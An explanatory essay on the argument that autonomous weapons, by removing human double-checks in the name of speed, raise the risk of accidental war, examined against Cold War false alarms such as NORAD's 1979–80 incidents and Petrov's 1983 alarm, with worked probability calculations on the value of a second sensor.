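# Loss of human double-checking under pressure for speed, and the risk of accidental war

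## The argument and the terms it uses

An accidental war is one that no political leadership chose and that begins with an error, a malfunction or an unintended act. People feared such a war throughout the Cold War, when early-warning systems on both sides gave false alarms of nuclear attack, and people checked and held back. In 2017 two researchers at German universities argued that a new class of weapons was bringing the danger back.

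*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) argues that armed forces have a strong incentive to field autonomous weapons because they want to react faster than the enemy, and people are slow. Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In fielding them, Altmann and Sauer wrote, armed forces discard "tried and tested mechanisms for double-checking and reconsideration". A double-check is a step in which a person or an independent source confirms a warning or a target before anyone uses force. Without that step, and with opposing algorithms reacting to each other in ways nobody can foresee, a crisis becomes less stable, in a way Altmann and Sauer found "unpleasantly reminiscent of Cold War scenarios of accidental war".

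Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, studies new military technologies and how arms control might prevent them. Frank Sauer, a scholar of international relations at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, had written a book on why the United States refrained from using its nuclear weapons. Both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and wrote as advocates. Their article in the journal *Survival* ends by calling for a binding international ban on autonomous weapons. Until then the debate had mostly concerned law and ethics, such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible for its errors. Altmann and Sauer wanted to add a reason for a ban that would still hold even if the weapons complied better with the laws of war.

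Altmann and Sauer had in mind a severe political crisis in which each side believes that war could break out and both have sent out swarms of armed drones that operate close together. They had written in the blog post *Speed kills!* (2016) that a coordinated attack by one swarm could wipe out the other within seconds. The control software on each side therefore has to respond to any sign of attack in a fraction of a second, by evading or by firing before its own weapons are destroyed. The software could mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, one swarm could turn suddenly, or a program could have a bug. Any of these could lead one side to fire in response to an attack that is not happening, which would put the other side under real attack.

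### Five premises

Behind that scenario stand five premises.

1. Speed gives a military advantage. A weapon that waits for a radio signal and a human decision loses time to one that does not, and Altmann and Sauer expected the faster side to win.
2. Armed forces that pursue speed remove the human double-check. No commander has to want it gone. People keep a role only where the delay they cause would not bring defeat or the loss of the weapons, and in fast combat few such places remain.
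3. Opposing algorithms interact in ways that nobody can test beforehand. Each side can try out its own software, but it cannot rehearse against an enemy program that it has never seen.
4. In the Cold War, human checks kept false alarms from becoming wars. Time made the checks possible: ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.
5. A mistaken clash or a false alarm can grow into a war, or can push a war already under way to a higher level of violence, in the worst case from conventional to nuclear weapons.

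The conclusion is that the risk of accidental war is higher than it would be if people still double-checked. The argument includes no estimate of how much higher.

The argument depends on some of its five premises more than others. It would still hold without the unpredictable interaction of algorithms, because a single machine that mistakes sunlight for a missile is dangerous enough when nobody can overrule it. Interaction increases the danger by adding errors that neither side's software would have produced alone. Speed does not have to give a real advantage, as long as armed forces believe that it does. But the argument does need its claims about the Cold War and about escalation to be true. If the old checks did little, losing them would matter little. If a drone battle that nobody ordered reliably never spread beyond the drones, it would waste money but not lead to war. The removal of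 the check was still a forecast in 2017, since Altmann and Sauer regarded autonomous weapons, as they defined them, as not yet operational.

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz laid the groundwork for the argument in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Two months later, in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), Scharre drew an analogy with the 2010 stock-market crash to warn delegates of a "flash war", meaning fighting that starts or spreads through machine reactions faster than people can intervene. Within days of that presentation, Velez-Green (2015), a research intern at CNAS, used the phrase in Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, along with several examples that Altmann and Sauer later adopted. Their own article makes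 the argument without the phrase.

### Who decides, and how fast

In these debates, "autonomous" means that a machine performs a task without a person, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. The CNAS presentation compares a toaster with a mine, which are both very simple automatic devices but do different jobs. A homing missile steers itself, but it does not count as an autonomous weapon because a person launched it at a particular target. A missile does count if it circles over an area until its own software finds something to hit.

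Altmann and Sauer defined "autonomous" more narrowly, reserving it for systems that will operate for long periods in open, changing surroundings. They called the older defensive guns and missiles on ships and trailers "automatic", but conceded a considerable grey area between the two. Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, classed such defences as autonomous weapons. They counted more than 30 countries that already operated them under human supervision, to protect bases and vehicles from rockets, mortars and missiles that arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot.

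A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides. It is not a weapon and was not Altmann and Sauer's subject, but their reasoning also applies whenever the person has too little time or too little independent information to check a recommendation before approving it.

People usually describe the human role in terms of a "loop." A human in the loop must approve each use of force, and the machine waits for that approval. A human on the loop watches the machine and can stop it, but the machine does not wait for approval. A human out of the loop cannot intervene. Whether someone on the loop can stop the machine depends on how much time they have, so Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) counted weapons as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the person was on the loop in name only.

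Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, stated this dependence on time more exactly. A system's damage potential is the harm it can do after it starts to fail and before a person corrects it. It depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes, so a weapon that fires faster does more harm during the same human delay. A person in the loop keeps the damage potential low and so serves as a fail-safe, a feature that makes a system stop or do no harm when part of it fails. Scharre argued that someone who must approve every shot can halt after the first bad one, not that people make fewer mistakes than machines. An autonomous weapon might go on engaging the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software might do so at the same time.

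Stock exchanges have another kind of fail-safe, rules that automatically suspend trading when prices fall too fast. Altmann and Sauer noted that these rules work because an authority over all the traders can enforce them. Hostile states have no such authority over them, so in war, as Scharre put it, no arbiter can call "time out".

### Stability in a crisis

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or in haste. Altmann and Sauer took their version from a 1985 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology. The report classed weapons as destabilising if in a crisis they add significant incentives to start a nuclear attack, and above all to "attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information". A stable crisis can still end in war, but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence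 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes stability as a state in which only deliberate wars occur, because two sides that both wish to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first.

How long a nuclear power can safely wait before responding to a warning depends on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks provide this capability because an attacker has trouble finding them. A government that is sure of it can wait out a doubtful warning, because it can still strike back if the warning proves true. A government that expects to lose its missiles on the ground is more likely to adopt launch on warning, which means firing them when it is warned of an attack, before any enemy warhead lands. It must then finish all its checks within the decision time, the interval between the warning and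 the last moment at which it can still respond. Changes in weapons can increase the pressure to launch on warning. Altmann and Sauer recalled that this happened when the superpowers put several separately aimed warheads on one missile, which gave each side more reason to fear a disarming first strike.

Drones and other conventional weapons matter here because they can threaten nuclear forces, or appear to. Altmann and Sauer feared that swarms might attack missile launchers, command posts or antennas, and thought this possibility would make nuclear-armed opponents more nervous even if no attacker had much confidence of success. Horowitz describes another risk, as one of several arguments in a debate he considers open. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war at machine speed, before they have had time to think, have a reason to adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation, which gives commanders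 authority over nuclear weapons in advance.

### Accidental war and its neighbours

If a swarm fires at a glint of sunlight and the exchange spreads, the war is accidental, because the first shot was a mistake and neither government wanted what followed. A human double-check can prevent such a war because the mistake comes from a false belief, which a person with enough time can correct.

Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that has an unintended effect on the other side. Suppose a navy in a conventional war hunts enemy submarines and sinks one that carries nuclear missiles. The enemy concludes that an attempt to disarm it has begun, and readies the rest of its nuclear forces. Double-checking the report of the sinking does not help much, because the report is true and the enemy's mistake is about why the submarine was sunk.

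Unauthorised use means people fire without permission, as when a missile crew launches with no order from the capital. The error lies in who acted, since the warning or the target may be genuine. In a deliberate surprise attack, the leadership wants war and might send a swarm of small drones to kill the enemy's leaders in the first minutes. Altmann and Sauer believed autonomous weapons would make this more tempting too, because such weapons keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, can be cheap, and can overwhelm a defence from many directions at once. But they treated it as a separate danger from unwanted escalation, and a double-check offers no protection against a government that means to attack.

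A real crisis can fit more than one of these terms. One side may fire a shot by accident, the other may retaliate deliberately, and the first may then misread the retaliation. By the third exchange, which term applies matters less than whether anyone had time to ask what happened.

Altmann and Sauer wrote that the escalation they described requires both opponents to have autonomous weapons. This condition fits the interaction of algorithms better than it fits the missing double-check, because one automated battery can fire on a false alarm even if the opponent has no such weapons. They also expected autonomous weapons to spread, because autonomy is largely a matter of software, which is easy to copy and steal, and many of the sensors and other parts are sold for civilian use. They thought it very likely that other countries would follow once a leading military power deployed such weapons.

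## How double-checks stopped Cold War false alarms

Altmann and Sauer assume that human checks kept Cold War false alarms from becoming wars. Historians can test this against plenty of American evidence, because senators, auditors and White House staff wrote about the alarms of 1979 and 1980 at the time. The Soviet side left almost no documents, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

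### The American warning system

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated the 1980 alarms, explains how the system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and ground radars picked up the missile itself some minutes later. Because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects, a natural heat source that misleads a satellite should not show up on radar. Engineers called this use of two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology".

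The data went to four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, judged whether an attack was under way. The others were the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts. Other sensors reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. If the NORAD display showed a submarine attack, an officer at SAC could therefore check it against a second display whose data had not passed through NORAD's computers.

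Officers discussed doubtful signals in telephone conferences at three levels. A missile display conference connected the duty officers at the command posts. A threat assessment conference added senior commanders, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and triggered initial steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had convened one by the time Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980.

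### November 1979: test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at the command posts showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation reached the live display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. The press blamed a training tape that someone had loaded by mistake, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls that a distortion.

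Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm of November 9, 1979, to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. The staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. But within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the radars and satellites were working normally, yet the radars had detected none of the missiles and the satellites had detected no launches. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time at eight minutes, with the test data that caused the alarm running for three of them.

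By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, but neither the president nor the defense secretary was on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. Popular accounts describe a larger response. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that American bombers and missiles were on "full alert" that day, but Brown's memorandum contradicts this.

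Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled that his military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. That check ended the alarm before it reached the president. The date is uncertain, since the National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979 and Kimball places it in June 1980.

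### June 1980: a faulty chip

Seven months later, a fault in the equipment linking the command posts caused another false alarm. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and within seconds it showed 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Even so, less than two minutes after the first reading, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Brown's memorandum to Carter, published by the National Security Archive, records that SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first reading. It also records that the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles after twelve minutes, and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

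Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and the screens at different posts did not match. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a missile display conference and then raised it to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explained this as a way to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the higher conference came with its own set of actions, and the Pacific Command's flying command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The conference ended about half an hour after the first false reading.

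A failing chip caused the false alarm. NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message to show that the lines were working. The message had the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos at random. NORAD's officers had no display of what their own equipment was sending, so they could not see the false warning that SAC was seeing.

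On 6 June, NORAD was running the same set-up to try to reproduce the fault when the false attack appeared again, and SAC again ordered crews to start engines. Officers did not escalate this alarm as far as a threat assessment conference, according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that afternoon. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists 6 June among the threat assessment conferences in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), apparently by mistake.

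Bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape, so SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of attack. This need for speed meant that checking came after the alert, though SAC could reverse the alert if it proved false. After June 1980 the Air Force required the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare the data from the sensors with the data from NORAD before sounding the alert.

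Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, since the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part. A GAO witness told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These assessments can both be right, because crews sat in bombers with the engines running because of a 46-cent chip, but an attack would still have required many more decisions by senior commanders and civilians.

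### How often warnings needed a second look

The best series of numbers comes from NORAD and appears in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant (Marsh, 1985).

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
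| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers held 18,795 missile display conferences. In 999 of them, about 5 per cent, they had to work out whether something threatened North America. Six times they went on to hold a threat assessment conference.

Not all of these were false alarms, and NORAD did not label them all that way. Many routine conferences dealt with natural sources of heat that resembled a missile, or with sensors that technicians had just repositioned. Even the possible threats included real launches, such as Soviet tests. Marsh attributes the rise over the years to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet testing and new criteria for calling a conference. By contrast, Brzezinski's *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978) gave Carter an official count of only seven false alarms since 1960.

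The table also gives little information about the kind of error that caused the two best-known alarms. Hart and Goldwater found that all the routine conferences of 1979 and early 1980 began with something the sensors picked up or with a change to the sensors. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false data that arose inside its own computers and communication lines. Its spokesmen thought such data appeared two or three times a year.

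### Petrov and the Soviet launch procedure

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellites that watched American missile fields. The computer reported one launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out a likely cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite, the missile base in Montana and the sun were in line that night, a few days after the equinox, and high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor.

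The computer had raised the alarm without human help. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but they could see no launch in the picture from the satellite's sensors. Petrov reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, and that the satellite system was new and unproven. He was well placed to judge the system because his regular job was to refine its software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes.

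The alarm apparently went up the whole chain automatically, as far as the General Staff, according to Pavel Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces and one of the three who explained the reflections, therefore disputes the popular account, repeated by Kimball, that Petrov prevented a war by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. Petrov did judge the alarm false, but Podvig thinks the higher command centres would probably have reached the same judgement without him, and finds no evidence that anyone there was considering acting on the warning.

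Podvig argues that the worst plausible outcome of the 1983 alarm was a "preliminary command", which would have opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. In peacetime the Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership agreed in a conference call to send this command. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation of the attack, which would normally mean nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Even after a single explosion, the leaders could have chosen not to respond.

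The Soviet Union could wait because it expected enough of its forces to survive an attack and strike back. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Podvig's account is persuasive on procedure, but he has to infer what frightened leaders would have done from the rules they were supposed to follow. He acknowledges that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone. An incident in the mid-1970s provides some evidence of how officers treated a suspect order. A malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. One obeyed, while the others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it.

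If Podvig is right, Altmann and Sauer's premise still holds, but Petrov was one check among several, and the strongest protection was a posture that did not require anyone to decide quickly. Such a posture can change. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, argued that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when planners adopted an option to launch while an attack was still under way. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed the use of nuclear weapons in response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects that the wording may serve to keep an attacker guessing, but says that actually adopting launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

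### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. A Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula detected it and by all indications generated an alarm, which seems to have reached a command centre in Moscow. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising the use of nuclear weapons, to talk to his commanders.

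Podvig doubts that the terminals were active that day. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that aides demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after. What happened inside the Russian system is still in dispute, including who resolved the alarm and how long that took. If the leadership did confer, it could at most have issued the preliminary command under the standard procedure, and no account claims that it did.

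The Norwegian rocket case is better evidence of a failed check. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice most likely never reached the radar operators, and the rocket was much larger than any they had seen from that site. With the notice, they could have explained the signal at once. Norway later changed its notification procedure.

### What a working check consisted of

In both American alarms, officers outside NORAD had data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. A second officer watching a screen fed by the same computer would have seen the same attack and added little. Petrov was worse off because his picture came from the same satellites that had set off the alarm. He could use it to catch a software mistake, but it was no substitute for another sensor. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began watching the missile fields from a second angle,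 with a satellite over the Atlantic, so that sunlight could not blind both views at once.

Independent data help only if someone treats a disagreement as a reason to stop. Early on 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast indicated that a missile from a submarine would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described listening on the telephone as NORAD repeated that it had high confidence in the system, and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left. Technically, he wrote, the duty officer at the Pentagon should have brought in Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. He was right to do so, since the radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

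People also compared the warning with what they expected a real attack to look like. Petrov thought five missiles were too few, and in June 1980 the numbers jumped around in a way that no real attack would produce. This judgement drew on knowledge of politics and strategy that the warning computers did not have. But it could also mislead, and Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first.

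These checks took time. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet missile test produced a track whose possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the threat assessment conference lasted five minutes, and the officers only had to wait until it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

Marsh calculated how much time the system allowed for a double-check. A second type of sensor would confirm a launch between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after it happened. If a missile took 30 minutes to arrive from the Soviet Union, the president would then have 17.5 to 20.5 minutes to decide. If it took 12 minutes to arrive from a submarine off the coast, the president would have 2.5 minutes at best, and at worst the time to respond would run out before the confirmation arrived. Double-checking a submarine attack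 was therefore already close to impossible in the 1980s, unless the government was willing to absorb the first blow, and the drone swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe would have only fractions of a second.

### Doubts about the record

A false alarm that ended in nuclear war might have left nobody to write its history, so the surviving record would be a run of successes whether the checks were good or the world was lucky. The NORAD counts partly address this problem because they also include what happened well short of war. Of 999 possible threats, officers took six to a threat assessment conference and none to the president. If the checks had worked only by luck, more alarms should have reached the upper levels. But no alarm ever reached a missile attack conference, so the counts don't show how a president would have handled one.

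Because no attack ever came, an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have had a perfect record. The history shows that people declined to believe false warnings, which is what it takes to avoid an accidental war, but not that they could have told a false warning from a true one. Podvig thinks Soviet operators were sceptical largely because their equipment was so unreliable. Better equipment produces fewer false alarms, but people also have less reason to doubt the ones it does produce.

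People caused some of the alarms too. Human error helped to put the test data on NORAD's screens in 1979. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East, showing the system to a visiting party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Every higher command centre, including the General Staff, received a warning of an apparent missile attack from China, and the army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 Soviet computers processed a calibration track of an American missile as real. A machine that nobody could interfere with might have raised fewer alarms, but other people, further up the chain or at another command post, caught these mistakes. The cases are therefore stronger evidence against relying on any single operator than against human checks.

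The hardest objection to answer is that officials might not dismiss a false alarm during a crisis. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the American alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, because nervous officials might have launched bombers or done more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* similarly warns that such errors are common enough that one may eventually happen at a bad moment. Podvig's evidence gives some support to this concern. Soviet officers could dismiss alarms partly because they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war. During such a crisis or war, the same expectation would make an alarm more believable.

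However, false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did not lead to war, and Petrov made his decision in one of the tensest autumns of the Cold War. But these are only a few cases, and neither side was shooting at the other's forces on a large scale, as both would be in the conflicts Altmann and Sauer had in mind.

In a crisis, the other side is also watching. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the alarms of June 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond, starting a chain reaction. An official would give no assurance and said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

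## What a second check is worth, in numbers

In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed apparent attacks because a second source showed nothing. How much such a result should lower a commander's estimate of the probability of an attack depends on how reliable the sensors are, how likely an attack seemed beforehand, and whether one fault could affect both sensors. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines these factors. The check also has to finish before the deadline, and whether it can is a separate calculation.

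### What a second sensor adds

If a sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet periods, an alarm is 99 times as likely during an attack as in a quiet period. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds of an attack by that ratio. If commanders thought an attack 10 per cent likely before the alarm, the odds were 1 to 9. The alarm raises them to 99 to 9, a probability of about 92 per cent. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 such situations, the sensor would catch 99 of 100 attacks and give 9 false alarms in 900 quiet periods, so 99 of the 108 alarms would be real.

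If a second sensor, equally good and independent of the first, shows nothing, the two readings cancel out. Silence is 99 times as likely when there is no attack as during one, so the odds of an attack return to 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent. If the second sensor also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 99.9 per cent.

If the second sensor detects nothing, commanders' estimate of the chance of an attack returns to what it was before the alarm. In a crisis, that means it falls from 92 per cent to 10 per cent, which is still worrying.

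On an ordinary night the starting chance of an attack is far smaller. If it is 1 in 10,000, again an illustrative figure, a million such periods would contain 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and 9,999 false alarms. A single alarm therefore means an attack only about 1 per cent of the time. If the second sensor is silent, the chance drops back to 1 in 10,000. Even if both sensors raise an alarm, the chance reaches only about 50 per cent.

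Petrov started from the belief that a surprise attack was unlikely, which would have justified doubting the alarm even if his equipment had been good. A second sensor matters most in a crisis, when leaders are already afraid and a false alarm from the same equipment is believable.

Nobody can measure the starting chance of an attack, and there are no real attacks on which to test a sensor's detection rate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such probabilities may be fuzzy because they rest on so little evidence. The arithmetic is more useful for estimating how much a second sensor changes the probability of an attack than for estimating the probability itself.

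A second check also raises the chance of missing a real attack. If commanders act only when both sensors raise an alarm, they react to a false attack in 1 quiet period in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, but they miss almost 2 per cent of real attacks instead of 1 per cent. Paté‐Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, proposed a way to calculate the risks of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond under four policies, ranging from launching after impact to launching on warning.

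### When both sensors can fail together

All of this depends on the checks being independent. A second screen fed by the same computer as the first should leave the commander's estimate at 92 per cent.

Partial dependence also makes a second check much less useful. If half of the first sensor's false alarms also appeared on the second, both would give a false alarm together in 1 quiet period in 200, fifty times as often as independent sensors would. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 10,000 before the alarms, two alarms would mean an attack about 2 per cent of the time. A commander who wrongly believed the sensors were independent would put the chance at 50 per cent.

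Marsh calculated how rarely two independent sensors would give false alarms at the same time. The calculation used a rate of one serious false alarm a year, based on six threat assessment conferences in six years. For two false alarms to look like one attack by intercontinental missiles, the second would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first, so that both lasted through the three minutes it takes to carry out a launch order. The chance of that is 27 minutes divided by the minutes in a year, or one such coincidence in 19,467 years. If a warning from one sensor were enough, a president might have to decide whether to launch about once a year.

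The gap between one year and 19,467 holds only if false alarms arrive independently and at a steady rate. In June 1980 one faulty chip produced two false attack warnings three days apart. If alarms were independent and averaged one a year, the chance of a second within three days would be below 1 per cent. A real rocket that is not an attack is a harder problem. A missile test or a research rocket gives off heat that a satellite can see and reflects radar waves, so both kinds of sensor can correctly report a launch while officers misread its purpose. A shared fault that nobody has found yet is a systematic source of uncertainty, and the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) states that analysts can adjust for such a source only after somebody has recognised or at least anticipated it.

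NORAD's rules weakened the second check in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Bruce Blair's account, in which NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning advance judgements about whether the Soviet Union was likely to attack. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In calm times, both illustrative sensors would have to raise a false alarm to meet this standard, which happens in 1 quiet period in 10,000. Once tension counts as a positive sign, a false alarm from either sensor is enough, which happens in about 2 per cent of quiet periods, or about 200 times as often.

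Tension raises the starting chance of a real attack in Bayes' rule, but it is not an observation of missiles. Giving it the weight of a sensor means assuming that tension is 99 times as likely in an attack as otherwise. Blair also reported that NORAD worried about sabotage, so in a nuclear crisis it would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. A sensor that shows no missiles is therefore reassuring only if officers can confirm that it is working, as they did in November 1979.

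### How many alarms outlast the deadline

Waiting for another reading improves the evidence but leaves less time to respond. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice for an analyst who can alert a leader now or wait to learn more. The downside of waiting depends on how long alarms take to resolve.

Suppose a warning system produces N serious false alarms a year. People need m minutes on average to resolve one, and the decision time is D minutes. If resolution times follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution, the number still unresolved at the deadline each year is about

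N × exp(−D/m),

where exp(−D/m) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −D/m. Barrett and colleagues use this expression for the share of alarms that stay unresolved. The following figures are illustrations with N = 10.

| Decision time D | Mean resolution time m | D/m | Unresolved alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 | 0.07 |
| 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 | 1.35 |
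| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| 4 minutes | 1 minute | 4 | 0.18 |
| 4 minutes | 48 seconds | 5 | 0.07 |

Cutting the decision time by 60 per cent, from 10 minutes to 4, multiplies the number of unresolved alarms by twenty. Leaders would face more than one a year instead of one about every 15 years, even though neither people's judgement nor the equipment has got worse.

Under an exponential distribution, an alarm that has already lasted five minutes is no closer to being resolved than a new one. Real checks often have to wait for a particular event, such as the moment when a missile would come into a radar's view. If that moment comes eight minutes after the alarm, a four-minute deadline makes the check impossible, but the formula would still count most alarms as resolved. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the exponential form for mathematical reasons rather than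 on the basis of data.

In the drone battles that Altmann and Sauer describe, the exact shape of the distribution of checking times hardly matters. If a person needs two minutes on average to check an alarm and the swarm has to react within one second, more than 99 per cent of false alarms will still be unresolved at that point. To resolve 99 per cent of them in time, a check would have to take about a fifth of a second on average. Only a machine could check that fast, and it would have to use separate evidence to count as a second check.

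### Whether AI can buy the time back

Horowitz sets out the case that AI might also give leaders more time to think, contrary to Altmann and Sauer's expectation. As missiles get faster, software that recognises a launch sooner could "buy back time" for a leader to consider the response. Under less pressure, the leader could reason more deliberately and would be less likely to strike hastily on a false warning.

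Earlier detection adds to D. In the illustration, raising D from 4 to 5 minutes lowers the number of unresolved alarms from 1.35 to 0.82 a year. AI could also speed up the check by comparing data from many sensors or searching for known faults. Halving m to 1 minute while D stays at 4 lowers the number to 0.18. That reverses most of the increase from the original 0.07, but 0.18 is still nearly three times as high.

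If the number of alarms stays the same, the gain from AI outweighs the loss of time when D/m rises, that is, when AI shortens the check by a larger proportion than faster weapons shorten the decision time. If both halve, the number of unresolved alarms does not change. If there were more alarms, D/m would have to rise further to compensate. If the software gained its extra minute by reacting to weaker signals, a 65 per cent increase in serious false alarms would cancel the benefit.

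The software's answers also have to be right. Suppose it halves the resolution time but wrongly confirms some false alarms as attacks. Once it does this with about 12 per cent of the alarms it resolves, the wrong confirmations and the unresolved alarms together exceed the 1.35 a year that people, working more slowly, would have left unresolved. Even this comparison understates the software's risk, because it counts a wrong confirmation the same as an unresolved alarm, and a leader who hears that the software has confirmed an alarm does not know there is reason to doubt it.

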